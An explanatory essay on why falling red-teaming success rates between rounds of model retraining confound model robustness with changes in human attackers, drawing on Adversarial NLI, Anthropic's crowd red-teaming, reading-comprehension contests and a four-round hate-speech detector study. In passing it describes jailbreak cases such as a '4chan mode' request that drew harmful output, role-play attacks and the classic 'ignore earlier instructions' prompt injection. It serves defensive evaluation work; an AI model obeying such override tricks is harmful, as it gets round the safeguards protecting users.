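# Measuring robustness gains when the human attackers also change

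## What a fooling rate measures

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before someone malicious does. Attacks on a language model are usually text, such as a trick question, a role-play, or a long conversation that steers the model towards giving dangerous instructions or making an ordinary mistake. Developers train the next version on these failures, and they also count failures to judge whether that version is more robust, meaning harder to break.

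Together the two uses make a loop. A group of people tries to break a model or classifier, called the target model. Other people check each apparent success, and it counts as a break if the model really failed. The developer then retrains the model, often on those attacks, and invites people to attack again. Each period of attacks on one version is a round. The fooling rate, which red-teaming papers call the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of tries that end in a break. When it falls from one round to the next, the obvious conclusion is that the retraining worked.

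That conclusion assumes that the attackers stayed the same, which they rarely do. Between rounds, people practise, get bored, leave or join, and the organisers may raise the pay or rewrite the instructions. A change in the fooling rate therefore combines the effects of changes in the model and in the attacker pool, which means the people who attack in a given round, with their skills, tools, instructions and pay.

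### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the loop on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a further sentence is correct, incorrect or neither. Crowd workers received a passage and one of those labels, and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misjudge. After each try they saw the probability the model gave to every label, and they continued until the model erred or they ran out of tries. Two other people then had to agree with the writer's label, and a third settled disputes.

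Verified model errors made up 18.33% of examples in the first round, 8.07% in the second and 8.60% in the third. But the third round added news, fiction and other sources, and on its Wikipedia passages alone the share was 6.92%.

A fixed test set becomes less useful once models have learned its quirks, whereas human attackers look for whatever weaknesses the current model still has. Nie and colleagues wanted a moving target for this reason. They wrote that a lower error rate indicates a better model "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". That assumption is doubtful for their own rounds, because pay rose as the rounds got harder, the limit on tries went from five to ten, and the source texts changed in round three. Each of these is a confound, meaning that it changed along with the model and could itself have affected the rate.

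### One equation, two unknowns

A small model makes the problem exact. Let p be the probability that a try succeeds, a the skill of the attackers and r the robustness of the target model. Then suppose that

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − r

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when p is 50%, +1 at about 73% and −1 at about 27%. Each extra unit of skill multiplies the odds of a break by roughly 2.7.

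Chess ratings and rankings of language models rest on the same idea. In the Bradley–Terry model of contests, every player has a strength, and the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two players' strengths. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the results determine those strengths only up to a multiplicative constant, so doubling every strength changes no prediction. On the logarithmic scale, this means that adding the same number to a and r leaves p unchanged. A single fooling rate therefore fixes only the difference between skill and robustness.

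In chess this does no harm, because players share opponents and the web of games puts everybody on one scale. The loop of attack and retraining has no such web. The attackers of round one meet only the first model, and those of round two only the second. Subtracting one round from the other gives

logit(p₂) − logit(p₁) = (a₂ − a₁) − (r₂ − r₁)

and nothing in the two rates supplies a₂ − a₁. The designs that do separate the two changes add the missing games, for instance by sending the same people against both versions. In Adversarial NLI, the fall from 18.33% to 8.07% is a fall of 0.94 in a − r. If the pool had meanwhile become better by 0.5, the model gained 1.44. If the pool had become worse by 0.5, the model gained 0.44, less than a third as much.

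Three invented cases show how far wrong the plain reading can go.

If a pool of attackers and a model are evenly matched, the fooling rate is 50%. Suppose retraining then raises the model's robustness by 1, and practice raises the attackers' skill by 1. Attackers with their round-one skill would now succeed only 27% of the time. But because the attackers improved as much as the model, the second round again gives 50%, and the developer wrongly concludes that the retraining did nothing.

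If robustness rises by 0.5 while attacker skill falls by 0.5, perhaps because people are tired, the fooling rate drops from 50% to 27%. This looks like the large improvement in the first case, but the original pool of attackers would still fool the new model 38% of the time. On the logit scale, half of the apparent gain came from the drop in attacker skill.

In the last case, neither the model nor any attacker's skill changes. The pool has ten experts who succeed on 60% of their tries and ninety novices who succeed on 10%. If everyone makes the same number of tries, the overall rate is 15%. When the experts leave, it falls to 10%. A developer who put these two rates into the equation would wrongly credit the model with a robustness gain of 0.46.

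Even a stable pool gives a slightly distorted result if its members differ in skill and an analyst treats its average as the skill of a typical member. Suppose the experts stay and the model improves by 1. The experts' rate drops to 36% and the novices' to 4%, for an overall rate of 7.1%. A uniform pool that also began at 15% would have dropped to 6.1%.

### What changes in the attackers, and which way it pushes

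In the table, a gain is "too small" when the change in attackers hides part of the model's improvement and "too large" when that change makes the improvement look bigger than it is.

| Change between rounds | Effect on the later fooling rate | Apparent robustness gain |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, feedback, tips from other attackers | Rises | Too small |
| Strategy | Rises if attackers drop methods that retraining has blocked; falls if they move to weaker ones | Either |
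| Turnover (who belongs to the pool) | Falls if strong attackers leave; rises if weak ones do | Either |
| Fatigue or boredom | Falls | Too large |
| Pay | Usually rises with a bigger bonus per break; may fall if the pay rewards quick submissions | Too small with a bigger bonus, otherwise either |
| Better tools | Rises | Too small |
| Instructions | Rises or falls with their content | Either |
| A stricter standard for a break | Falls | Too large |

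Some of these effects, such as practice, can be large. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reports that one annotator's share of successful attacks rose from zero to 61% over four sessions. For turnover, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) attributes fluctuations in an unchanged model's fooling rate to differences between the crowd workers in each round.

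*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of tools by randomly assigning crowd workers to different ways of writing questions for the same question-answering model. Workers who were offered a bonus for fooling the model, but had no tool to help them, succeeded with 1.86% of their questions. When a text generator suggested questions and answers that workers could edit, the rate rose to as high as 9.53%. In the fastest arrangement, the time per validated model-fooling question fell from 4,863 seconds to 668. On the logit scale, the increase from 1.86% to 9.53% equals 1.7 units of skill, almost twice the change between the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI. The tasks differ, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but a developer who gave attackers such a tool between rounds could easily hide a real improvement in the model.

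In the same experiment, workers asked only to write questions, with no model to beat and no bonus for beating one, still fooled the model 0.63% of the time. Telling workers to attack the model, showing them its answers and paying them for success roughly tripled that rate. Bartolo and colleagues changed all three together, so their figures cannot show how much of the increase came from the pay.

The wording of attackers' instructions also matters, at least when the attacker is a language model. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real exercises with human attackers, rewrote them into 45 versions, and gave each version to the same language model, which then attacked five target models, including itself. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they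 didn't. The success rate was lower with explicit definitions of harm (15.1%) than without them (18.7%). Examples and definitions were tied to particular source texts, so other features of those texts may account for part of these differences. Feffer and colleagues conclude that exercises with different instructions are not comparable. This is slightly too strong, since a known instruction effect could in principle be subtracted, but someone would first have to measure that effect on human attackers.

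The standard for counting a break is the easiest of these to overlook because it is not part of the attack itself. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the error rate was 29.68% before checking and 18.33% after. Had the organisers begun checking only in round two, they would have reported a fall to 8.07% from 29.68% rather than from 18.33%, with the same models and the same workers.

The evidence for fatigue is the weakest here. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people attacked a model for 45 minutes each and then rated the workload. Effort scored highest of the six scales, and one person asked to stop early. Such people would plausibly do worse in a third or fourth session, but a single session cannot show this.

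### Why one number for skill is too few

The equation treats skill as a single quantity, and there is some evidence that this is a fair first approximation. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) paired language models as attackers and targets in more than 600 combinations. For each target, they fitted the logit of the success rate as a linear function of the gap between the two models' scores on a broad knowledge test. The line fitted well for most targets, which is close to what a − r predicts if test scores are used as proxies for a and r. Four early Llama models did not fit and were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of how Meta had trained them for safety.

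The equation also wrongly implies that an attacker who does better than another against one model will do better against every model, because it treats skill as one number. Panfilov and colleagues found that two automated methods, PAIR and TAP, had higher success rates overall, but Crescendo, which works over several turns of conversation, and PAP did better against the more robust targets. A target can also be easier to fool with some kinds of content than with others. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), a study of hate-speech detection, found that threatening language fooled the detector 18.2% of the time on average, and support for hateful entities 55.4%.

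The size of a robustness gain between rounds of attacks therefore depends on which methods the attackers use. Suppose method A works on 40% of tries and method B on 20%, and retraining cuts A to 5% but leaves B alone. If attackers use only A, the fooling rate falls from 40% to 5%. If they notice the change and switch to B, it falls from 40% to 20%. If they used B all along, it stays at 20%. All three results correctly describe the same retraining. Attackers do shift in this way. Numerical reasoning featured in 38% of the round-one breaks that Nie and colleagues analysed, 32% of those from round two and a still smaller share from round three, though the new source texts may have contributed to the last drop.

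### What the rate is an estimate of

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat a success rate as a statistical estimate. Anyone who compares two success rates to say that one system is safer is comparing the underlying quantities they estimate, which statisticians call estimands. For attacks on language models, they argue, a threat model has to define that quantity by specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and how often, and under what conditions they work, including their resources and information.

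On this view, a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. One is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. The authors give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that no sample size can fix. They found the same mistake in a published comparison of two automated jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse), which had success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 89% figure, a goal counted as met if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% figure was based on one response per goal. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

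The other condition is measurement validity, which asks whether the recorded rate is a good measurement of the quantity that the threat model defines. A judge, human or automatic, decides what counts as a success, and judges err. If α is the true success rate, the expected recorded rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system shows 60% and the other 46%. That happens when the judge catches 90% of real successes on the first system and wrongly flags 30% of failures, against 76% and 16% on the second. Retraining often changes how a model phrases its refusals, so a judge's errors may well differ between two versions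 of one model too.

Their examples are mostly automated, but the argument also applies to human rounds if the attacker pool counts as one of the conditions. Round one then estimates how often pool one breaks model one, and round two estimates how often pool two breaks model two. A claim about retraining needs to compare how often the same pool breaks each model. The raw rate is still useful to a developer who wants to know how often today's attackers get through, since that measurement should include the effect of their practice. In the first invented case above, where the rate stayed at 50%, they get through as often as before.

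Chouldechova and colleagues show that repeating the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark and then reruns the benchmark, the procedure is identical but the comparison is invalid. The same is true of replaying last round's attacks against a model that has trained on them. However, someone measuring toxic speech in English and French must use different materials to measure the same thing.

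### Per try, per person, per hour

A fooling rate also depends on its denominator. In the session reported in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, twenty people made 82 attacks, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% per attack, or 80% if the ambiguous ones count as successes. There were 2.6 successes per person and about 3.5 per hour, over nearly fifteen hours in total. Each attack was a whole conversation, with 6.7 exchanges on average, and the rate would be about 9% if each exchange counted as a separate attack.

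The per-try rate comes closest to p in the equation. It is also the easiest to dilute, since attackers who send many careless messages lower it even if the model hasn't changed. A per-person rate, such as the share of people who find at least one break, depends on how long each person keeps trying. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one break in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 10%, that is 41% for five tries and 65% for ten. Automated attackers show the same climb. In one setting of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test of AI agents, success rose from around 37% at the first iteration to over 85% within three.

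Rates per hour are better suited to systems that almost nobody breaks, where what matters is how much effort a break takes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty for breaking a guarded version of the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and a method succeeded only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden queries. A later public challenge had eight levels, and The Decoder reported in February 2025 that one participant had passed them all after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective effort. That is one success per 300,000 messages, or one per 3,700 hours, and the defence lasted six calendar days.

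Current work uses more than one denominator. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares two defences by serious vulnerabilities per jailbreaking attempt, and finds 2.2 times fewer with the newer design. For its final system, it reports that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no attack that drew answers to all eight target queries as detailed as an undefended model's. If all of those hours were spent on that system, and each hour was equally likely to produce a success, zero successes would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as one per 570 hours. The second assumption is doubtful if attackers learn, because their last hundred hours are then more likely to produce a success than their first hundred.

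Fooling rates measured per try and per unit of time can change in opposite directions. On Wikipedia passages, the crowd workers in Adversarial NLI needed 6.4 tries on average in round two and 7.4 in round three, so the newer model looks harder to fool. But the average time per verified break fell from 355 seconds to 337, which makes the same model look easier to fool. The time fell because the workers had become quicker at each try, taking about 46 seconds instead of 56.

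## How much attackers differ and how fast they learn

Real pools of attackers are at least as uneven as the imaginary pool of experts and novices in the last section. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowd workers in the United States and tried to estimate how good each worker was.

### Anthropic's crowd workers

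Each worker held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something offensive or harmful. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The assistant ran on one of twelve models, three sizes of each of four types. The first type was a plain language model, and the second was the same model prompted with examples of good behaviour. The third used rejection sampling, where the system generated sixteen replies and showed only the two that a scoring model scored as least harmful. The fourth used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that the scoring model rates highly.

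About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. If half of those 50 had left between two rounds, other people would have had to make about 40% of the attacks.

The busiest attackers were not necessarily the best. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some of these workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group, and they could produce many attacks by changing the letter and the group.

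To estimate skill, Ganguli and colleagues took the lowest harmlessness score that the scoring model gave to any reply in a conversation. They then fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

score = m + u + intent + platform + error

Here m depends on the target model and u on the attacker. The next two terms correct for how harmful the worker's stated plan was and which of two hiring platforms the worker came from. This is close to the a − r equation, with one number for the person and one for the model. However, a low u means a skilled attacker, because low scores mean harmful replies. Workers who attack several models help put those models on one scale, just as shared opponents help put chess players on one scale.

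Ganguli and colleagues plot u for each worker with a 95% confidence interval. They give no figure for the spread, and write only that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. This kind of model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, so the plot probably understates the differences among people who made few attacks. The scoring model was also trained on the workers' own choices between replies, so a worker with an unusual idea of harm could look ineffective.

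Workers' ratings of their own attacks are no more reliable as a measure of skill. By those ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded. But when three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement was weak. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. A worker with a high self-rated success rate may be good at attacking or may just rate their own attacks generously.

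It is also unclear whether the twelve models faced comparable attackers. Ganguli and colleagues write that they assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. Yet their appendix lists differences in workers' ability as a possible confound, because different people attacked different types and sizes of model. Random assignment does not rule this out, because when 50 people make most of the attacks, chance alone can give one model stronger attackers than another.

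Workers also could not have been randomly assigned across all twelve models from the start, because the rejection-sampling and RLHF models did not exist yet. Both needed the scoring model, which Anthropic trained on attacks against the largest prompted model. That prompted model received 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total, and many of them must have come before the later models existed.

The main findings held after correcting for individual ability. Rejection sampling made models hardest to break, and RLHF models became harder to break as they got larger. But u is a single number for a worker's whole time on the project, so the equation can't account for workers improving. If they had become better attackers by the time they attacked the later models, the measured advantage of those models would be too small.

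Other records also show large differences between attackers. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study with 92 participants, found that people who already knew about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often and in more ways, though novices succeeded too. Participation in public contests also varies widely. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) counted a median of 18 attempts per user on one platform, and 37,698 from the most active user.

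### Four sessions against an unchanged model

The cleanest way to see attackers learn is to keep the model fixed and track their success rate. The organisers of a 2022 workshop on adversarial data collection kept a question-answering model fixed and asked teams to write 100 questions each that would fool it. The questions had to be answerable from a short passage.

One team of three, all with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, described its sessions in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. One annotator working alone, apparently the same person each time, wrote about half of the questions, and two or three people working together wrote the rest. The rates below leave out questions that the team thought the platform had scored wrongly.

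| People in the session | Questions written | Questions counted | Share that fooled the model, session by session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 43 | 0, .44, .50, .61 |
| Two | 37 | 32 | .57, .60, .58, .62 |
| Three | 14 | 13 | .50, .33 |

Much of the apparent learning curve in the first row depends on the opening zero. The totals fit the four published rates only if the first session had three to five counted questions. Someone who fools the model half of the time would score zero in a four-question session about one time in sixteen. Without the zero, the rise is slight. The second and fourth sessions could, for instance, have been 4 successes out of 9 and 11 out of 18, and two more successes in the second session would then have reversed their order. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few examples.

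If the rise from .44 to .61 was real, it was large enough to matter. It is a gain of 0.7 on the logit scale, about three-quarters of the change between the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI.

The rates in the two-person sessions started near the lone annotator's final rate and showed no trend. However, the pairs changed from session to session because the three lived in different time zones, so the rates do not show the effect of any one person's practice. Each session also had only about eight counted questions, too few to reveal a modest trend.

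Part of the solo rise may also come from annotators choosing better passages. They could skip any passage that looked unpromising, and the team kept no record of the skips. Choosing passages well is a skill for an attacker, but a rate that rises for this reason doesn't mean the annotator got better at fooling the model on a given passage.

Larger projects have reported that attackers learn, but without measuring each person's learning. *Learning from the Worst*, for example, reports that its hate-speech annotators became more skilled and wrote more adversarial content as the work went on.

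### General skill, knowledge of one model, and shared tricks

When attackers succeed more often against a fixed model, they may have gained general skill that helps against most models, learned that model's particular weaknesses, or picked up ready-made tricks that people share. The difference matters a great deal once the developer replaces the model.

The winners of the workshop's question-writing contest relied on both skill and knowledge of the model. In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) reported a model error rate of 62%, pending validation by the organisers. They began by listing things that are difficult for language models in general, such as negation, reasoning about numbers, and sentences whose structure misleads the reader until the last word, so the list would be useful against many models.

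The team also ran pilot experiments on the target model. When given a passage about Stephen Austin, a coloniser of Texas, and asked about the Golden Globe awards, the model answered that Austin had won Best Actor in 1997. It tended to return an answer of the right type, here a person's name, whatever the question was. The team used this in its official questions by steering the model towards the wrong name in passages that mentioned several people. The practice took place outside the contest, so even the team's first official question benefited from it. A developer may be wrong to treat the first recorded round as the work of beginners, because attackers may have practised on the model beforehand.

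The smaller team found another bias in the model, towards short answers. When the team asked for the "full location" of a television plot, the model answered "South Pacific Ocean", although the passage described a mysterious island somewhere in that ocean. Knowing about this bias would be useless against a new version trained to give complete answers, but the annotators would keep their general sense of what makes a question hard.

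The best account of how attack techniques spread is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, most of them for fun or out of curiosity. The interviews took place between December 2022 and January 2023. The attackers exchanged prompts on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and adapted what others had posted. Even professional red teamers collected attacks from Twitter.

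A shared trick can raise an attacker's success rate without any practice. Anthropic's staff found one that was missing from the crowd workers' 38,961 attacks. They asked the RLHF model to enter "4chan mode", named after an internet forum known for offensive posts, and it produced harmful output. If one worker had discovered this and shared it with the others, the whole pool might have improved by the next day.

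Tricks also stop working over time. Inie and colleagues separate strategies, such as persuasion or role-play, from techniques, which are concrete ways of carrying them out. They catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques, and found that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. If a developer blocks a well-known role-play prompt, for example, attackers can still invent another role. Some approaches stopped working from one week to the next during the interviews. One interviewee said that Riley Goodside, another participant, had observed that the classic form of prompt injection, which tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions, seemed not to work at all on Anthropic's model. The interviewee suggested that it might have been useful only from early to late 2022. He expected attacks to last longer if they exploit real ambiguity about what is appropriate.

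When a method fails, attackers keep mostly their judgement. Another interviewee described having enough intuition about a model's abilities to make "snap judgments about what techniques will work". The interviews cannot show how fast such intuition grows or how common it is. Inie and colleagues recruited the most active participants in online discussions and people they recommended, and deliberately reported few counts. Their study is good evidence that attackers replace blocked methods, but it provides no evidence of how much this affects success rates.

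An attacker's general skill should remain almost as useful after a model update. Knowledge of the old model helps only where the new one has the same weaknesses, and retraining on past attacks is meant to remove them. Tricks that attackers share in posts remain useful despite turnover among attackers, because newcomers can read them on their first day, but developers can read the same posts and block the tricks.

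Practice that builds attackers' general skill hides a model's improvement, but practice that teaches them the old model's weaknesses can exaggerate it, because the old model then looks weak compared with a replacement that nobody has studied yet.

Suppose attackers begin with a 27% success rate, and practice adds 0.5 on the logit scale in general skill and 1 in knowledge of the model. Their rate rises to 62%. The developer then releases a version that is just as easy to break overall but has different weaknesses. The attackers' knowledge of the old version no longer helps, so their rate drops to 38%, which looks like a robustness gain of 1 on the logit scale. Once they learn the new weaknesses, the rate returns to 62%. A test that ended before then would have reported a gain that was only temporary.

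### No recent learning curves

The current size of these effects is unknown. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how each human red-teamer's success rate changes over repeated sessions against an unchanged model.

Some recent projects collected part of the data needed for such a curve. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players and eleven challenges. The logs recorded who solved which challenge and when, but the paper gives totals for each challenge over time. Those totals rise as more people arrive and finish, whether or not anyone improves. Following single players through the contest would help only partly, because the challenges differed in difficulty and a player who solved one moved on to another. Mulla and colleagues used timestamped logs spanning 400 days, but the models behind some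 challenges changed during that period.

Smaller studies are usually too short to measure learning. The twenty participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* had one session each and made about four attempts on average, too few to tell improvement from luck. Researchers also cannot easily reconstruct a learning curve from attackers' own notes. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no structured record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should.

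Without such curves, a developer has no standard way to correct a change in the fooling rate for attacker learning. Even a good average from other attackers would be risky to use, since one pool can be mostly beginners and another mostly professionals. When Anthropic recruited for the bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, applicants ranged from newcomers to full-time bug-bounty hunters, and most of those invited had broken language models before.

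## Four rounds of attacks on a hate-speech detector

A developer without learning curves can still keep every attack and run it against other versions of the model. *Learning from the Worst*, the hate-speech project by Bertie Vidgen and three colleagues, includes this comparison for four rounds of attacks.

Between September 2020 and January 2021, twenty trained annotators wrote short messages to fool a hate-speech detector. Some were hateful messages meant to pass as harmless, and others were harmless messages meant to be flagged as hateful. The first target model, M1, was trained on 468,928 entries from eleven public datasets. After each round, the team trained a new model on the earlier data plus most of that round's roughly 10,000 new entries, and the annotators attacked the new model.

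| Round | Target model's training data | Share of entries that fooled it | New conditions for the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1: public datasets | 54.7% | No advice on the model's weaknesses |
| 2 | M2: adds round 1 | 34.3% | Suggested lines of attack; half of the entries are edited copies |
| 3 | M3: adds round 2 | 27.8% | Real-world hate as source material; no templates |
| 4 | M4: adds round 3 | 27.7% | An assigned target group for each person |

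The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which error rates are for hateful entries and which are for harmless ones, so the total error rates are safer to use. On the logit scale, these totals fall by 0.84, then 0.30, then 0.005.

The team thought these figures might understate the improvement because its annotators had become more skilled. If so, the model may have improved between rounds three and four even though the figures stayed flat. But other things changed besides the annotators' skill.

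### Changes that had nothing to do with the model

In round two, the team gave annotators "pivots", lines of attack taken from earlier research. An annotator might misspell a slur, or put an insult in a sentence about how much the writer loves something. An annotator writing harmless text might quote hateful language to condemn it, or swear about a bad day. Good advice raises the fooling rate, so this change probably hid some of M2's improvement.

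The ban on templates, such as the fill-in insults that some of Anthropic's crowd workers reused, probably lowered the fooling rate. Annotators could no longer use one discovery to fool the model many times, so the rate could fall even if the model had not improved.

It's harder to say whether the new source material helped or hindered the attackers. In round three, annotators based their entries on hateful content they had found online. In round four, each also had a group to focus on, such as Muslims or women, and searched hostile forums for subtle examples, as well as for harmless discussions of the group that a detector might flag. This research gives attackers better ideas, but it also keeps them closer to realistic language, and contrived sentences may be easier to get past a detector.

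The attackers also changed. Ten annotators worked for twelve weeks, and the other ten joined only for the last four. Many of the later attacks may therefore have come from people with little practice. Pay seems to have stayed at £16 an hour, whereas it rose during Adversarial NLI.

A less obvious change is that, from round two onwards, half of the entries were perturbations, meaning small edits that turn a hateful message into a harmless one or the reverse. Round one had no perturbations, and annotators wrote the later ones without seeing how the model reacted. The overall error rate of 36.6% fits the four separate rates only if perturbations count as attempts to fool the model, so part of the fall after round one could come from adding entries that nobody had tested on the model. If perturbations fooled M2 20% of the time, for instance, the original attacks must have fooled it 49% of the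 time, which is not far below round one's 54.7%.

Some evidence suggests that this dilution was small by round four. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued the project for three more rounds and defined the error rate on original entries only. They report that it rose 35 points, to over 60%, between rounds four and five. That puts round four somewhere above 25%, close to the 27.7% that includes perturbations. These figures don't show how large the dilution was in round two, where it would matter most.

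### Every model against every round

After each round, the team set aside a tenth of the entries as a test set. Running all four models on all four test sets makes each test set a replay set, which is a fixed collection of past attacks. Models compared on the same test set face the same attacks, so differences between attackers don't affect the comparison.

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "hateful" and "harmless". Each label's F1 combines how often the model is right when it applies the label with how often it applies the label to entries that deserve it. A perfect detector scores 100, and a coin flip scores about 50 on an evenly split set. In the table below, "target" marks the model annotators were attacking when they wrote the entries, and "trained" marks a model trained on other entries from the same round.

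| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 4, development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 44.84 (target) | 54.42 | 66.07 | 60.91 | 55.46 |
| M2 | 90.17 (trained) | 66.05 (target) | 62.89 | 60.87 | 63.17 |
| M3 | 91.37 (trained) | 77.14 (trained) | 76.97 (target) | 74.83 | 74.40 |
| M4 | 92.01 (trained) | 78.02 (trained) | 75.89 (trained) | 75.97 (target) | 76.42 (target) |

The last column uses the round-four development set, a second sample of that round's entries. It serves as a second test because the team tuned each target model on the latest round available at the time, so none of these four had been tuned on round four. A development set is normally a poor test because developers use it to choose training settings.

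The scores marked "target" add little to the fooling rates. In M1's round, 54.7% of entries fooled the model, so its accuracy was 45.3%, close to its macro F1 of 44.84. M2's accuracy was 65.7% and its macro F1 was 66.05. For M3 and M4, macro F1 is about four points higher than the accuracy implied by their fooling rates, but F1 and accuracy are different measures and each test set has only about a thousand entries.

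M3's relation to the attacks also changes between rounds, so its falling scores (91.37, 77.14, 76.97 and 74.83) shouldn't be read as a record of attackers getting better. M3 had trained on the first two rounds, was the target in the third, and had no connection with the fourth. The team cites lower scores on later test sets as a sign that the content became harder. But M1, which never trained on any of the rounds, did worst on round one, when by the team's account the annotators were still learning.

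### Why a model looks worst on its own round

M1's score of 44.84 is lower than a coin flip would get. M1 scores between 54 and 66 on attacks that annotators wrote for its successors. The difference is a selection effect, because the round-one annotators had spent weeks looking for text that M1 got wrong.

Suppose two detectors each misclassify 30% of the messages people write, and their mistakes are unrelated. Annotators attack the first detector and keep only the messages that fool it. The first detector classifies none of these messages correctly and the second about 70%, although the two are equally robust. The hate-speech rounds have the same bias because annotators saw the model's prediction on each attempt and could write more of whatever fooled it. The bias is milder there because failed attacks stayed in the data.

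The 45-point gap between M1 and M2 on round one overstates the gain in robustness, because the annotators had aimed their attacks at M1 and M2 had been trained on those attacks.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured how specific such attacks are to the model they target. They collected reading-comprehension questions and kept only those the target model got wrong, so the target scored zero exact matches on its own set. They then retrained the same kind of model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. The retrained models got between 11.6% and 18.9% right, so some of the target's apparent weakness was specific to its training run. The hate-speech table averages five training runs per model, which should remove part of this bias against the target but not the part that all the runs share.

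Models of the same family share weaknesses too. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took existing test sets and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 different models. Filtering with stronger models lowered the scores of nearly all models. Scores fell most for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter, which usually dropped several places in the ranking. The human-written attacks of Adversarial NLI showed a similar pattern. On rounds two and three, most models scored around chance, while RoBERTa-Large, the kind of model that the crowd workers had attacked, scored markedly below it. Phang and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence because their comparison included only two attacked models. They advise against judging how hard a test is by the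 score of the model used to build it.

All four hate-speech detectors were RoBERTa models, so attacks written to fool M4 probably lower M3's score somewhat too. Comparing M4 with M3 is therefore fairer than comparing it with an unrelated detector.

The problem persists with stronger models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions that was filtered to remove items a model could answer from the options alone. The filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5 got 20.4% of the remaining items right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of those items right under the same condition.

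### When the detector improved

The fooling rate suggests that most of the improvement came from the first retraining. The table puts the best-supported gain at the second.

M2 beats M1 by nearly 12 points on round two's attacks, even though annotators had aimed them at M2, which is good evidence of progress. Neither model had trained on round four's attacks or been their target. The two models tie on that round's test set, but M2 leads by almost eight points on its development set. M2 is slightly behind on round three's test set. The first retraining clearly fixed the weaknesses that annotators had used in round one, but how much it helped against other attacks is uncertain.

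The same doubt does not apply to M3. It beats M2 by 14 points on round four's test set and 11 on the development set. It also leads by 14 points on round three's test set, even though the attackers in that round were trying to fool M3. Yet the fooling rate fell by only 6.5 points between rounds two and three, about a third of the earlier drop.

The new material from round two seems to have produced this gain. A model trained on round two's entries alone scored 74.88 on round four's test set, level with M3, while one trained on round one's entries alone scored 52.37. Annotators began using pivots and writing perturbations in round two. Either change could have made the data more useful, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

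The fooling rate barely changed between rounds three and four. M4 scored 1.1 points higher than M3 on round four's test set and 2.0 points higher on its development set. The selection effect works against M4 on these sets, so its real advantage may be somewhat larger. On round three's test set, however, M4 scored 1.1 points lower than M3, although M4 had trained on that round and the attackers had targeted M3. Repeated training runs of one model typically differ by close to a point. Most plausibly, M4 was slightly better than M3, but the data are also consistent with no gain.

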